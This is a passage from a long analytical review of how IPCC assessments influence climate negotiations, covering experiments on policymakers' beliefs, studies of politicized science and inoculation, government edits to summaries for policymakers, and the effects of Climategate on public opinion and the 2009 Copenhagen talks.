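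The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with European MBA students who had spent months preparing for a simulated climate negotiation. (The paper reports 140 students in one place and 113 in another.) The students began with similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts, and a quarter of them adopted the forecasts almost exactly. Their median confidence in their original estimates was also lower, at 4 out of 7, compared with 5 for the policymakers.

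Negotiators and the other policymakers at the conference started with similar beliefs and confidence, but the negotiators ended up further from the forecasts. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been wary of giving answers that conflicted with their country's position. If so, their answers partly reflected bargaining positions, and they may have learned more than they showed, like the informed government in Wolitzky's example.

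All the policymakers saw a chart with the average forecast and a box covering 90 per cent of the models' predictions. For some, the chart also marked each model's estimate, and their answers moved closer to the forecasts than the others' did, except on the probability of more than 4°C of warming. The students responded about equally well to every version, so the designers of an assessment would learn little by testing its charts on students.

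This experiment resembles treaty-making more than the threshold games do, although it measured only what people said in one interview. It suggests that a new assessment will change governments' stated beliefs slowly, even when nobody attacks it. Delegates repeating their old positions a week after a report comes out is poor evidence that they have rejected its findings.

### Telling people that science is politicized

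Researchers have mostly studied politicization through survey experiments on the American public. In *How Frames Can Undermine Support for Scientific Adaptations*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) tested messages about nuclear power. Some participants read about its environmental benefits, with or without a reference to a scientific consensus. Others also read that politics had coloured the science and made it hard to know what to believe. This statement lowered support for nuclear power and stopped the environmental argument from persuading people, even when the argument cited a consensus.

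The statement did not dispute any particular finding, so an accurate news story about governments fighting over a report might have a similar effect, even if its author wanted to defend the scientists. Such doubt also favours the status quo, which can mean not using a new technology and, in treaty talks, usually means having no treaty.

Attacks on a scientific consensus affect some people more than others. A 2019 review by John Cook, who studies climate misinformation, reports that misinformation about scientific agreement lowers people's estimates of that agreement, which in turn lowers their support for climate policy. According to the review, this misinformation affects political conservatives most and has little or no effect on liberals. Aaron McCright and colleagues likewise found that a message denying climate change shifted the views of American conservatives more than those of moderates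 and liberals.

### Warnings and corrections

Bolsen and Druckman (2015) tested whether warnings and corrections could counteract the politicization of science. Their 2,484 participants read about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by fracturing rock, or carbon nanotubes, a material few people know much about. Webinar slides from the Society for Risk Analysis (SRA, 2018) summarise the results. Politicization undermined the message that scientists agreed. Warning people beforehand that some would try to politicize the science worked better than correcting the politicized claims afterwards, though corrections could work well for people motivated to find an accurate answer. The pattern was largely the same for both technologies, which makes it a little more likely to hold for AI, though none of these experiments covered AI.

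*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of warnings. "Inoculation" here means exposing people to a weakened form of a misleading argument, with a rebuttal, before they meet the argument itself. The researchers first asked Americans to rate several false claims, and chose the most familiar and persuasive one. It came from the Oregon Petition, a website that claimed to have signatures from over 31,000 American scientists who saw no evidence that human carbon dioxide emissions would cause climate change (Wood, 2017).

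More than 2,000 people then took part in the main experiment. Before and after reading the messages, they estimated how many climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change.

| Messages shown | Average change in estimated agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 97 per cent of climate scientists agree | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97 per cent message, then the petition | About 0 |
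| The 97 per cent message and a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97 per cent message and a detailed rebuttal, then the petition | +13 |

A single misleading web page cancelled the effect of the message about consensus. A general warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of that effect. A more detailed warning, which explained among other things that very few of the signatories were climate scientists, preserved about two thirds. According to Neuroscience News, the warnings did not backfire on average among groups inclined to reject climate science.

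The detailed rebuttal's writers knew exactly which claim people were about to see, an advantage that a real assessment body would rarely have. Broader inoculation has done much worse. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti et al., 2024) tested six approaches on 6,816 people, including messages about scientific consensus and trust in scientists. Disinformation weakened belief in climate change, and the six approaches gave almost no protection. On this evidence, an assessment body could reasonably prepare rebuttals to attacks it can predict, such as familiar complaints about its funding, but it should not expect much from a general appeal for trust.

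Experiments that test a message without opposing arguments are even less reliable. *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, describes research in which right-leaning people became more supportive of regulating the fossil fuel industry after reading about health risks. The essay accepts Druckman's criticism that most such studies leave out the competing arguments people hear in everyday life, and concludes that these studies probably overestimated the effects.

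A message can also win support for a policy that does not need a treaty. Bayes, Molden and Druckman found in *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* that Republicans preferred adapting to climate change over limiting it, particularly when the researchers presented adaptation as a response to extreme weather. The framing had no such effect on Democrats, who preferred limiting climate change. A country can build its own flood defences regardless of what its neighbours do, so greater Republican support for adaptation is weak evidence about the chances of an agreement to cut emissions.

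Public opinion matters more where it can block a treaty. The US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can block a treaty. An attack on a scientific assessment could therefore damage a treaty's prospects in the United States even if it sways only conservatives and barely changes average national opinion. But these experiments mostly measured beliefs within minutes of a message, and people may forget an attack long before their senators vote.

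## What governments change in summaries for policymakers

Researchers can see what governments change in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers (SPMs) by comparing the draft that governments receive with the version that delegates approve. A few researchers have also attended the approval sessions and described how the changes came about.

### How much the text changes

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries for policymakers from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. Excluding figures and tables, the average summary went from 5,572 words to 7,270 in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

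For six of the eight SPMs, authors and delegates removed at most about one word for every six they added, which is not what one would expect if governments mainly cut findings they disliked. The exceptions were the 2007 summary on impacts, with almost one word removed for every two added, and the 2014 summary on mitigation, with one for every three. These two SPMs also lost the most figures, and both approval sessions were unusually tense. Mach and colleagues accept that cuts on this scale may have distorted the content. They also suggest that the SPM authors may have caused some of the tension by rewriting the drafts so heavily before the sessions that delegates could not keep up.

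Researchers who examined every change to the 2014 summary on impacts counted 886 revisions. The summary's writers made 598 before the session, in response to written comments from governments, and the other 288 came during the session. The session therefore produced about a third of the revisions but 46 per cent of the added length.

The team assigned most revisions two purposes from a list of eleven. Before the session, the authors revised mainly for clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. During the session, policy relevance rose from 6 to 15 per cent of the purposes, and adding further examples and concepts rose from 8 to 15 per cent.

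The word counts are solid, but the purposes assigned to the changes deserve more caution. The team relied on its own knowledge of why each change was made, and Chris Field, one of the four authors, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes Field calling the approval process "a little jewel". None of the team's eleven categories covered changes that served a government's interests. A politically motivated edit would have had to go under a heading such as "emphasis", "balance" or "policy relevance", so the method could not have found much politicization even if there had been plenty.

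Mach and colleagues also looked at passages that they and other participants remembered as politically sensitive.

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative carbon emissions | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
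| Box on "dangerous" climate change | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
| Transformation | Impacts, 2014 | 163 | 153 |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | Mitigation, 2014 | 911 | 1,027 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |

Most of these passages grew, often by more than the summaries around them. Delegates cut the text on international cooperation the most, and they also removed figures from the mitigation summary that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. They could agree on longer accounts of how far the climate had warmed and what the damage might cost, but found it much harder to agree on how countries should share the work. This is roughly what the treaty models would predict, since governments can learn from such findings what they stand to lose in a negotiation.

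The topic only partly explains what governments change. The two boxes both concerned Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. Delegates expanded one after long discussion and deleted the other later the same year. Mach and colleagues attribute some of the difference between such outcomes to how the chairs handled the sessions.

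### How delegates settle a sentence

*Governmental Approval* (De Pryck) draws on observation of IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, and *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes 2024) draws on interviews and observation. In both accounts, IPCC authors first try to answer delegates' objections in the plenary. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they join the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many remain unhappy, the chair sets up a "contact group", a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.

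When these talks fail, the IPCC can record the dissent in a footnote or delete the passage. Governments dislike being named in a footnote, which gives the authors some leverage over a lone objector. Larger groups of governments can hold out until time runs short and the others give up the passage to save the rest of the summary. The authors can also threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. According to De Pryck, the delegates became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign, and agreed on a text the next day.

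Relatively few governments do most of the talking. Hughes counted mentions of each government in summaries of the three working-group approval sessions of 2021 and 2022 by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental meetings. Around 30 governments formed the active core. The European Union and its members accounted for 24 per cent of the interventions, India for 15 per cent, Saudi Arabia for 11 per cent and the United States for 9 per cent. Many countries send a single delegate, who cannot attend two contact groups at once. When the IPCC announces that governments have agreed on a summary by consensus, many of them have simply not objected.

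Delegates formally agree on every line, but De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, a study of the 2014 synthesis report, concludes that the consensus applies to the document as a whole. This consensus consists of many accumulated compromises, some made much earlier in the assessment. A government can accept a sentence it dislikes because another sentence reflects its own concerns. Hughes describes delegates and authors later taking the wording they secured into climate negotiations and scientific debates.

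A forecaster who quotes one strong sentence from an approved summary for policymakers as the common position of almost 200 governments is probably claiming too much. The findings that a pivotal state repeats in its own statements, when nobody is offering it anything in return, are safer evidence of what that state accepts.

### "Discernible" human influence, 1995

In November 1995, delegates met in Madrid to approve the physical science summary of the second assessment. The central question was whether scientists could yet detect a human effect on the climate. The dispute was ultimately over whether to call the human influence "appreciable" or "discernible."

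Saudi Arabia objected repeatedly. Mohammad Al Sabban, the country's chief negotiator in the UN climate talks, led its delegation. Hughes reports that during the session the delegation exchanged notes with Don Pearlman, the head of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group. Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, worked out acceptable language with other delegates in a side meeting. The Saudi delegation stayed away, then objected when the text came back to the plenary. Santer lost his temper and said the Saudis could have raised these points in the side meeting. Al Sabban answered that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion".

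Saudi Arabia, by then isolated, dropped its objection rather than be the only country named in a footnote. The approved summary said that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on global climate. "Discernible" is weaker than "appreciable", since an effect can be detectable without being large, but the summary kept the finding that mattered for the negotiations.

The dispute extended to the full report after Madrid, when Santer revised the underlying chapter, partly to match the summary, and critics accused him of tampering with the science. IPCC procedures allow such changes, but the changes are awkward to defend in public because the summary is supposed to be based on the full report.

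### The carbon budget, 2013

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, shows that the idea was new to the IPCC in its fifth assessment. The fourth assessment, in 2007, did not include it and focused on the level at which governments should stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and how to get there at the lowest cost. In the fifth, the focus shifted to how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit before it had to stop.

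A carbon budget is awkward for negotiators because it sets a fixed total, so whatever one country uses is no longer available to the others. Lahn finds that the concept sharpened disagreements over fairness and strengthened calls for net zero emissions and for leaving fossil fuels in the ground. It also conflicted with a position that Saudi Arabia had defended since 1990. According to Hughes, the Saudi delegation regularly tried to stop IPCC texts from singling out carbon dioxide among the greenhouse gases.

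The finding still stayed in the summary, and the passage on cumulative emissions almost doubled in length. The approved text put the budget at about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon for a likely chance of staying below 2°C, counting carbon dioxide alone, and said people had already emitted roughly half of that by 2011. It also gave smaller budgets that allowed for other greenhouse gases, so a delegation that wanted those gases mentioned would also have got a tighter limit.

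Lahn mainly argues that this change came from inside the IPCC. Scientists used the ordinary steps of an assessment to redefine the problem, and governments approved the result. This gives some support to Haas's view that experts can shape what governments negotiate about. It is weaker evidence that experts can change what governments want, since oil exporters kept defending their exports.

### Country groups, 2014

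The dispute over country categories began years before delegates saw a draft. The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for developed countries, and governments were negotiating a successor while the IPCC prepared its fifth assessment. Many developed countries wanted the report to reconsider how it grouped countries. The larger emitters among the developing countries were already resisting this when the outline was approved.

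Governments raised the subject again in their written comments on the mitigation summary. Comments that Hughes links to developed countries called for more weight on present and future emissions, and one described broad labels such as "developing" as uninformative for policymakers. China objected that the draft emphasised emissions between 2000 and 2010 and neglected both the longer record and emissions per person. These are all reasonable scientific points, but each also favoured the negotiating position of the government that made it.

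The authors had prepared figures that grouped countries by income, which would have separated fast-growing economies from the poorest countries. When delegates met in Berlin in April 2014, a contact group discussed the figures for three days without agreement. Those who opposed the income groups said openly that policymakers would use them in the negotiations on a new agreement. Neither side conceded anything, and delegates deleted the figures together with the related paragraphs. (Hughes counts four figures. Mach and colleagues count three, plus ten panels from within figures.)

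The section on international cooperation lost two thirds of its words at the same session. Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the underlying chapter, describes the "grueling week" in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*. He writes that delegates in the contact groups "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". According to De Pryck, one of the disputed paragraphs was about the effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol.

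Governments deleted material only from the summary, and the chapter on cooperation remained in the full report. Some of the authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*, and Stavins posted the deleted section on a blog. Stavins objected only to the summary. *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up article in *Resources*, says that the full volumes largely present the research accurately and objectively. But far fewer people read a 2,000-page report than a 30-page summary, and negotiators cannot cite a chapter as text their governments approved line by line.

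### The sixth assessment

By 2022, some of the arguments had changed. In earlier assessments, Saudi Arabia had mostly questioned how certain the science was. In 2007, it joined China in trying to qualify the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. When governments met to approve the 2022 mitigation summary, Saudi Arabia instead tried to add the word "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. Hughes finds seven recorded attempts. The word limits a statement to emissions that are not captured, which leaves room to keep burning fossil fuels with carbon capture. A new argument for the same interest is what one would expect if Sarewitz is right that better science shifts a dispute without settling it.

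The same summary grew from 31 to 53 pages during approval. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted to make it harder to use, since short messages are repeated more widely in the press and in ministers' speeches. If so, added text, which Mach and colleagues mostly treat as a benefit, can also bury a finding. Word counts alone don't show whether the additions helped explain the findings or just made the summary tedious.

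Hughes's records of the March 2023 approval of the synthesis report show which governments put effort into the process. India sent six delegates, about twice its average for such sessions. St Kitts and Nevis sent four, three of them from Climate Analytics, a research and policy institute, though the country does not appear on the available participant lists for earlier synthesis approvals. At the working-group sessions of 2021 and 2022, Caribbean states had often defended the authors' text and pressed for attention to the 1.5°C goal and to loss and damage. Governments that want stronger climate policy also use the approval process to get the wording they need, although they more often agree with the authors.

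### Do summaries understate or amplify the science?

If oil exporters were the main influence on these texts, the summaries should be too cautious. Some researchers think that IPCC reports are too cautious for reasons that have little to do with governments. In 2013, Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", understating risks because of professional norms of restraint and the fear of being called alarmist.

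Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, report a shift in the other direction. They compared the SPMs of all six assessments from 1990 to 2023 with the technical summaries, which governments do not approve line by line, and with coverage in ten American and British news outlets. Language models scored about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. The SPMs leaned more towards the severe end of the evidence than the technical summaries did, and the news coverage leaned further still.

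The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the IPCC's use of extreme scenarios, publicised the results. His *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* explains that three models rated each pair on a scale from −2 to +2. If a technical summary projected a sea-level rise of 0.3 to 1 metre, an SPM that mentioned only the top of that range would score above zero. The average shift between the technical summary and the SPM was 4 to 13 per cent of the maximum, depending on the assessment, and was largest in 2007.

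That is a fairly small effect. An average of 13 per cent could mean that about a quarter of the claims moved up by one point and the rest did not move. Pielke writes in his subtitle that the summaries amplify the science "beyond what the underlying report actually says", but Galiani and colleagues write that the summaries stay within the IPCC's accepted scientific ranges. The shift comes mainly from stressing the larger numbers in those ranges, and hardly at all from choosing worst-case emissions scenarios. The direction was the same for all three models, which is somewhat reassuring, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Pielke calls the findings preliminary because the paper is a preprint and its data were not yet available.

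The study provides little evidence about what governments change, because it compares a document written by scientists with one that scientists drafted and governments then edited. The scientists may have picked the more striking numbers before any delegate saw the text. The 2007 result is some evidence of this, since the upward shift was largest that year even though Saudi Arabia and China were pressing for weaker language. A better test would be to score the drafts governments received against the versions they approved, using the same kind of documents Mach and colleagues collected.

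The method also depends on matching claims, so it cannot score passages that delegates delete. It would miss the cuts to the 2014 mitigation summary, even though they are among the clearest recorded cases of political editing.

Contrary to Pielke's claim, the results do not refute the idea of least drama, because the two arguments concern different steps. Brysse and colleagues wrote about how scientists judge the evidence, while Galiani and colleagues start from a text in which scientists have already made that judgement. A report could understate a risk and its summary could still emphasise the upper end of the report's range. On present evidence, SPMs probably give slightly more prominence to severe outcomes than the technical summaries do, while containing less than the full reports about which countries are responsible and what they should do.

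### Motives and treaties

Comparing drafts shows what changed and at which stage, but the reasons are much harder to establish. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied government comments on the 2022 mitigation summary and found a less direct influence than governments pressuring authors. The summary's authors were more likely to accept a comment when it came from the country where they worked. This held for both additions and deletions, and the changes were substantial.

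Authors employed directly by governments did not seem to favour their own side, which is evidence against the idea that governments simply pressure authors. Crippa and Bayer think career incentives influence authors, because governments control research funding and prestigious appointments. In their survey of 225 IPCC authors, 26 per cent named future academic or political appointments among their main reasons for taking part.

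A more innocent explanation may be that authors and officials from the same country read the same research and worry about the same gaps, so the authors find those officials' comments more sensible. In an experiment within the survey, authors judged comments attributed at random to different governments and did not favour their own government's. Crippa and Bayer argue that the experiment removed authors' usual cover for favouritism, since real author teams decide together and can point to the full report. They may be right, but the result fits the innocent explanation at least as well.

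The effect on a treaty is even harder to infer from the text, because approving a summary does not commit a government to its findings. In 2018, the United States joined the consensus on the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, but then had a statement added to the meeting record saying that its approval did not endorse all the findings. De Pryck notes that the United States later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at that year's climate summit.

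Bitter fights over wording also don't mean that talks will fail. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol two years after the Madrid session. In Berlin in April 2014, they could not agree to print a graph of emissions by income group, but 20 months later they adopted the Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target. The Berlin deletions were a good guide to what an agreement would have to avoid, but not to whether governments would reach one.

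## Climategate: opinion surveys and the negotiating record

In the autumn of 2009, a hacker copied more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a small group at the University of East Anglia in England that maintains one of the main records of global temperature. The emails spread online from 19 November, less than three weeks before governments met in Copenhagen on 7 December to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Police never identified the hacker, so the motive is unknown. Critics of climate science quickly cited the emails as proof that researchers had faked the evidence for warming, and called the affair "Climategate".

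### What the emails showed

In the most quoted message, written in 1999, CRU's Phil Jones described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He was preparing a graph of past temperatures for a World Meteorological Organization report. Researchers use tree rings to estimate temperatures before thermometer records began, but after about 1960 some tree-ring records show cooling while thermometers show warming. Jones left out the later part of those records and joined thermometer readings to the curve. By "trick" he meant a neat way of handling data, and the "decline" was in the tree-ring estimates, at a time when measured temperatures were at a record high.

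Climate researchers had already discussed the mismatch in journals, but readers could not tell from the graph that it existed. The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review, which former civil servant Muir Russell led for the university, concluded in July 2010 that the graph was misleading because the caption and text did not explain the join. The review also called CRU's responses to reasonable requests "unhelpful and defensive", and found evidence that someone might have deleted emails to make them unavailable to future freedom of information requests.

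The review cleared the scientists of the more serious charges and said their rigour and honesty were not in doubt. Its team downloaded weather station data from the original sources and found that the warming trend held whichever stations they used, with or without CRU's adjustments. It also rejected two claims that CRU scientists had misused the IPCC process, because the scientists belonged to large author teams and could not have settled the wording alone.

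A House of Commons committee had reached similar conclusions that March. According to UK Parliament's *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010), the committee saw no case to answer on dishonesty, as far as it had been able to consider the charge. But it found signs of a "culture of non-disclosure" at CRU and held the university responsible for much of the mishandling of information requests.

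Critics did not accept these verdicts. Montford argues in *Climategate Inquiries* that the three British inquiries were hurried and not independent enough of the people they investigated. The university commissioned two of them, so the complaint has some force on the inquiries' judgments of character and conduct, but much less on the temperature record, which anyone can check against public data.

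### The glacier error

At about the same time, journalists and officials drew attention to an unrelated mistake in the IPCC's 2007 report on impacts. According to The Independent, the report called the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner "very high". India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said the claim was not based on "an iota of scientific evidence".

In a statement on 20 January, the IPCC's leaders admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that its authors had not properly applied the Panel's standards (IPCC 2010). The error was in a chapter of the 938-page report and in its technical summary, neither of which governments approve line by line. The IPCC stood by its broader finding that glaciers would lose mass faster during this century.

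In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the Panel's procedures. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) judged the assessment process "successful overall" but found that its management had barely changed in two decades. Reviewers had sent 90,000 comments on drafts of the fourth assessment, which stretched the authors' ability to answer each one carefully. The council also criticised the impacts report's government-approved summary for policymakers for attaching "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute.

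The council recommended that the IPCC create an executive committee to act between the Panel's annual sessions, publish criteria for choosing authors, and respond faster to reports of errors. It also recommended guidelines on who could speak for the IPCC, because some of the Panel's leaders had appeared to advocate particular policies. The IPCC later set up the executive committee.

### What American surveys found

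*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compares two nationally representative surveys of American adults, one of 2,164 people in October and November 2008 and the other of 1,001 people from 24 December 2009 to early January 2010. It also gives figures from a May 2011 survey.

| Share of American adults who | Autumn 2008 | Winter 2009–10 | May 2011 |
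|---|---|---|---|
| Thought global warming was happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Thought humans were the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Were somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trusted scientists on the subject | 83% | 74% | 76% |

These falls are large, but the first two surveys were more than a year apart and the emails came out only in the last few weeks of that period. The researchers therefore asked people directly about the emails. Only 29 per cent had heard of them, and about a quarter of all adults had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 47 per cent said the story made them more certain that global warming was not happening, 11 per cent said it made them more certain that warming was happening, and 53 per cent said it reduced their trust in climate scientists.

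That means roughly one American adult in eight reported becoming more doubtful or less trusting. In the survey, 58 million Americans had followed the story at all, and fewer than half of them, about 27 million, said it had made them more certain that warming was not happening. *Climategate* (2013), a book chapter by the climate researcher Mike Hulme, instead gives about 58 million as the number whom the emails made more doubtful or less trusting.

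Even the smaller number probably overstates how many people changed their minds, since someone who had rejected climate science for years could truthfully say the emails had made them more certain. Among those who had followed the story, 80 per cent of conservatives said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9 per cent of liberals. These results came from a small sample, with a margin of error of about six points. The strongest predictor of lost trust was an individualistic worldview, which usually goes with opposition to government regulation. Age, sex, education, income and race together explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. Experiments on politicized science also found that attacks affected conservatives most.

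### The recession, politics and the weather

In 2009, before the emails became public, Gallup and Pew both found that Americans were becoming more doubtful about climate change. Leiserowitz and colleagues therefore treat the scandal as one cause among several, and conclude that it "deepened and perhaps solidified" a decline that had already begun.

The recession probably mattered a good deal. US unemployment rose from 6.6 per cent in October 2008 to about 10 per cent. People also gave lower priority to several other issues, including crime and illegal immigration, which suggests that economic worries were displacing other concerns. Leiserowitz and colleagues also cite Kahn and Kotchen's finding that concern about the environment fell where unemployment was high. But the recession explains the decline in concern about the climate better than the decline in belief that it is warming.

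Party politics could explain more of the change in belief. The House of Representatives passed a climate bill in June 2009, and politicians argued about it for the rest of the year. Conservatives would have heard their own side attack climate policy for months before the emails gave them a reason to distrust the scientists as well. The surveys cannot separate these influences. After the researchers accounted for ideology and worldview, Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to have lost trust, so following the party line is unlikely to explain the whole change.

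The change of government may have had the opposite effect on Democrats and independents, who became more optimistic about the environment after Barack Obama's election and so perhaps less worried. By 2009, American television networks had also cut the news airtime they gave global warming to about a fifth of its early 2007 peak.

The weather is a weaker explanation, because the decline was already visible in polls from November 2009, the third-warmest November on record in the United States. December was unusually cold and snowy, and the second survey began on Christmas Eve, so the cold may have influenced some answers.

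Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who had run his own climate survey in 2009, doubted that trust had fallen much. Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact* quotes him as saying that scientists were "overreacting" and that a sharp drop since his survey was "very unlikely". He was judging from experience, without a new poll. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite two polls from 2009, taken two weeks apart with identical questions, that showed an 11 per cent drop in trust in what scientists say about the environment. Different organisations ran the polls, so some of the drop may come from differences in method.

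### How long the effect lasted

Most people lost interest within weeks. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly 2014) summarises a study of Google searches by William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith. Searches for "climategate" halved about every six days and fell to a tenth of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's extramarital affair, news of which broke at about the same time, faded at the same rate. People searched for "global warming hoax" less in the year after the emails and the glacier error than in the year before.

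Anderegg concluded that the belief in permanent damage to public trust was "just not true". Search data cannot support that strong a conclusion. Hope (2014) points out in *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* that someone who searches for "hoax" may be looking for a rebuttal, and that people can stop searching because they have made up their minds. Anderegg's paper acknowledges that its data do not show how opinions changed.

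The May 2011 survey is better evidence. Eighteen months after the leak, the share of Americans who believed warming was happening had recovered half of its decline, but trust in scientists had regained only two of the nine points it lost, and the share blaming human activity was no higher than in early 2010. The economy was still weak, so the emails did not necessarily cause the remaining declines. The scandal's effect on the general public was probably small by then.

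Climategate's influence lasted longer among people who followed the subject closely. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) reports that sceptical blogs became more interested in the affair as the public lost interest. Maibach (2011) found that the emails had undermined belief in global warming among American television meteorologists, and possibly their trust in climate scientists. Viewers often learn about the climate from these forecasters, who could have passed on their doubts to people who never read about the scandal.

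### Saudi Arabia at Copenhagen

Four days before the conference, Mohammad Al Sabban, who had led the Saudi delegation in Madrid in 1995, told the BBC that the emails would have a "huge impact" on it. In *Climate e-mail hack 'will impact on Copenhagen summit'*, Black (2009) quotes him as saying that there was "no relationship whatsoever between human activities and climate change". He predicted that governments would not agree to anything that slowed their economies until new evidence had settled the question.

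Al Sabban raised the subject again on the opening day, when he proposed an independent international investigation, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 7 December 2009*. The National's *Copenhagen opens to controversy* quotes him as saying that trust was "definitely shaken", especially now that countries were about to accept economic sacrifices. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, defended the Panel's record of open and objective assessment.

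There is little sign that the emails changed what Saudi Arabia wanted. Luomi's *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar* (2009) traces the country's climate policy to its dependence on oil revenue and lists aims that included avoiding commitments and winning compensation for the effects of other countries' climate policies. WAMC's *Saudi Arabia Tries To Stall Global Emissions Limits* (2009) describes how the country's arguments changed over the years. Saudi negotiators first called the science inconclusive, then stalled and asked for $100 billion to $200 billion to cover future losses, and went back to denying the science once the emails appeared. After the conference, a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop described Saudi fears that demand for oil would fall before the country could diversify its economy.

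Other governments did not take up the Saudi argument. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not record anyone else raising the emails in the opening statements, although the Russell review notes that people at the summit referred to them often. The Mail & Guardian's *Copenhagen scientists slam 'Climategate'* (2009) reports that other negotiators condemned the theft as an attempt to discredit the science.

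Several governments also made new offers after the leak. The United States and China announced targets in the last week of November, and in early December India pledged to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 20 to 25 per cent by 2020. Officials had presumably prepared these pledges well in advance, and India's was voluntary. Still, a government that had come to doubt the science, or wanted an excuse, could have withheld its offer.

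### Why Copenhagen produced no treaty

The main disputes were clear on the first day. Developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto's limits on rich countries and negotiate a separate agreement under the UN climate convention. Australia, speaking for a group of mostly rich countries, called for a single new treaty, and Russia also wanted a single agreement. Bolivia said $10 billion a year for poorer countries was not enough, and the main group of developing countries agreed. Delegates discussing an extension of the Kyoto Protocol still had no formal negotiating text. Nigeria's delegate spoke of "deep distrust", referring to the negotiations rather than the science.

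Treaty prospects had worsened before the emails came out. *Copenhagen and the Consequences*, an article in the journal *Intereconomics*, says that hopes of a binding treaty suffered when it became clear in the autumn that the US Congress would not pass a climate bill in time. Other governments had little reason to bind themselves while the United States could not. A *Scientific American* account of leaked diplomatic cables describes German officials lowering expectations before the summit. One cable, dated 5 November, two weeks before the emails came out, records German calls for "strong U.S. leadership".

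The conference ended with the Copenhagen Accord, a political agreement with no binding limits on emissions. The text still recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, so the attack on the scientists did not keep their findings out. According to UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Climate Change Conference*, governments also agreed to create a climate fund and extended the two sets of talks. The National's *Saudi Arabia satisfied with Copenhagen result* reports that Al Sabban later said he was "satisfied" with the result. The outcome was weak, as he had predicted, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the emails.

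The emails are most likely to have done real damage in the US Senate. The climate bill had stalled there by the end of 2009 and never passed. Conservatives lost the most trust in scientists, and the bill needed some Republican votes. Senator James Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. But the bill also faced a recession, a long fight over health care and opposition from Democrats in coal-producing states. The scandal may have made a compromise a little less likely, though it would be hard to show that the bill lost even one vote because of it.

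Some commentators in 2009 expected the scandal to end climate policy. *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (Raman and Pearce, 2020) calls the outcome more mixed than people might have predicted at the time. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement six years after the leak, and Saudi Arabia joined it. Paris relied on national pledges, as the Copenhagen Accord had done, because governments still could not agree on who should accept binding limits. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who had answered questions about the emails for days after the leak, is blunter in *10 years on* (2019), writing that "no political decisions have ever been made based on 15th Century trees".

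### The attack on Benjamin Santer

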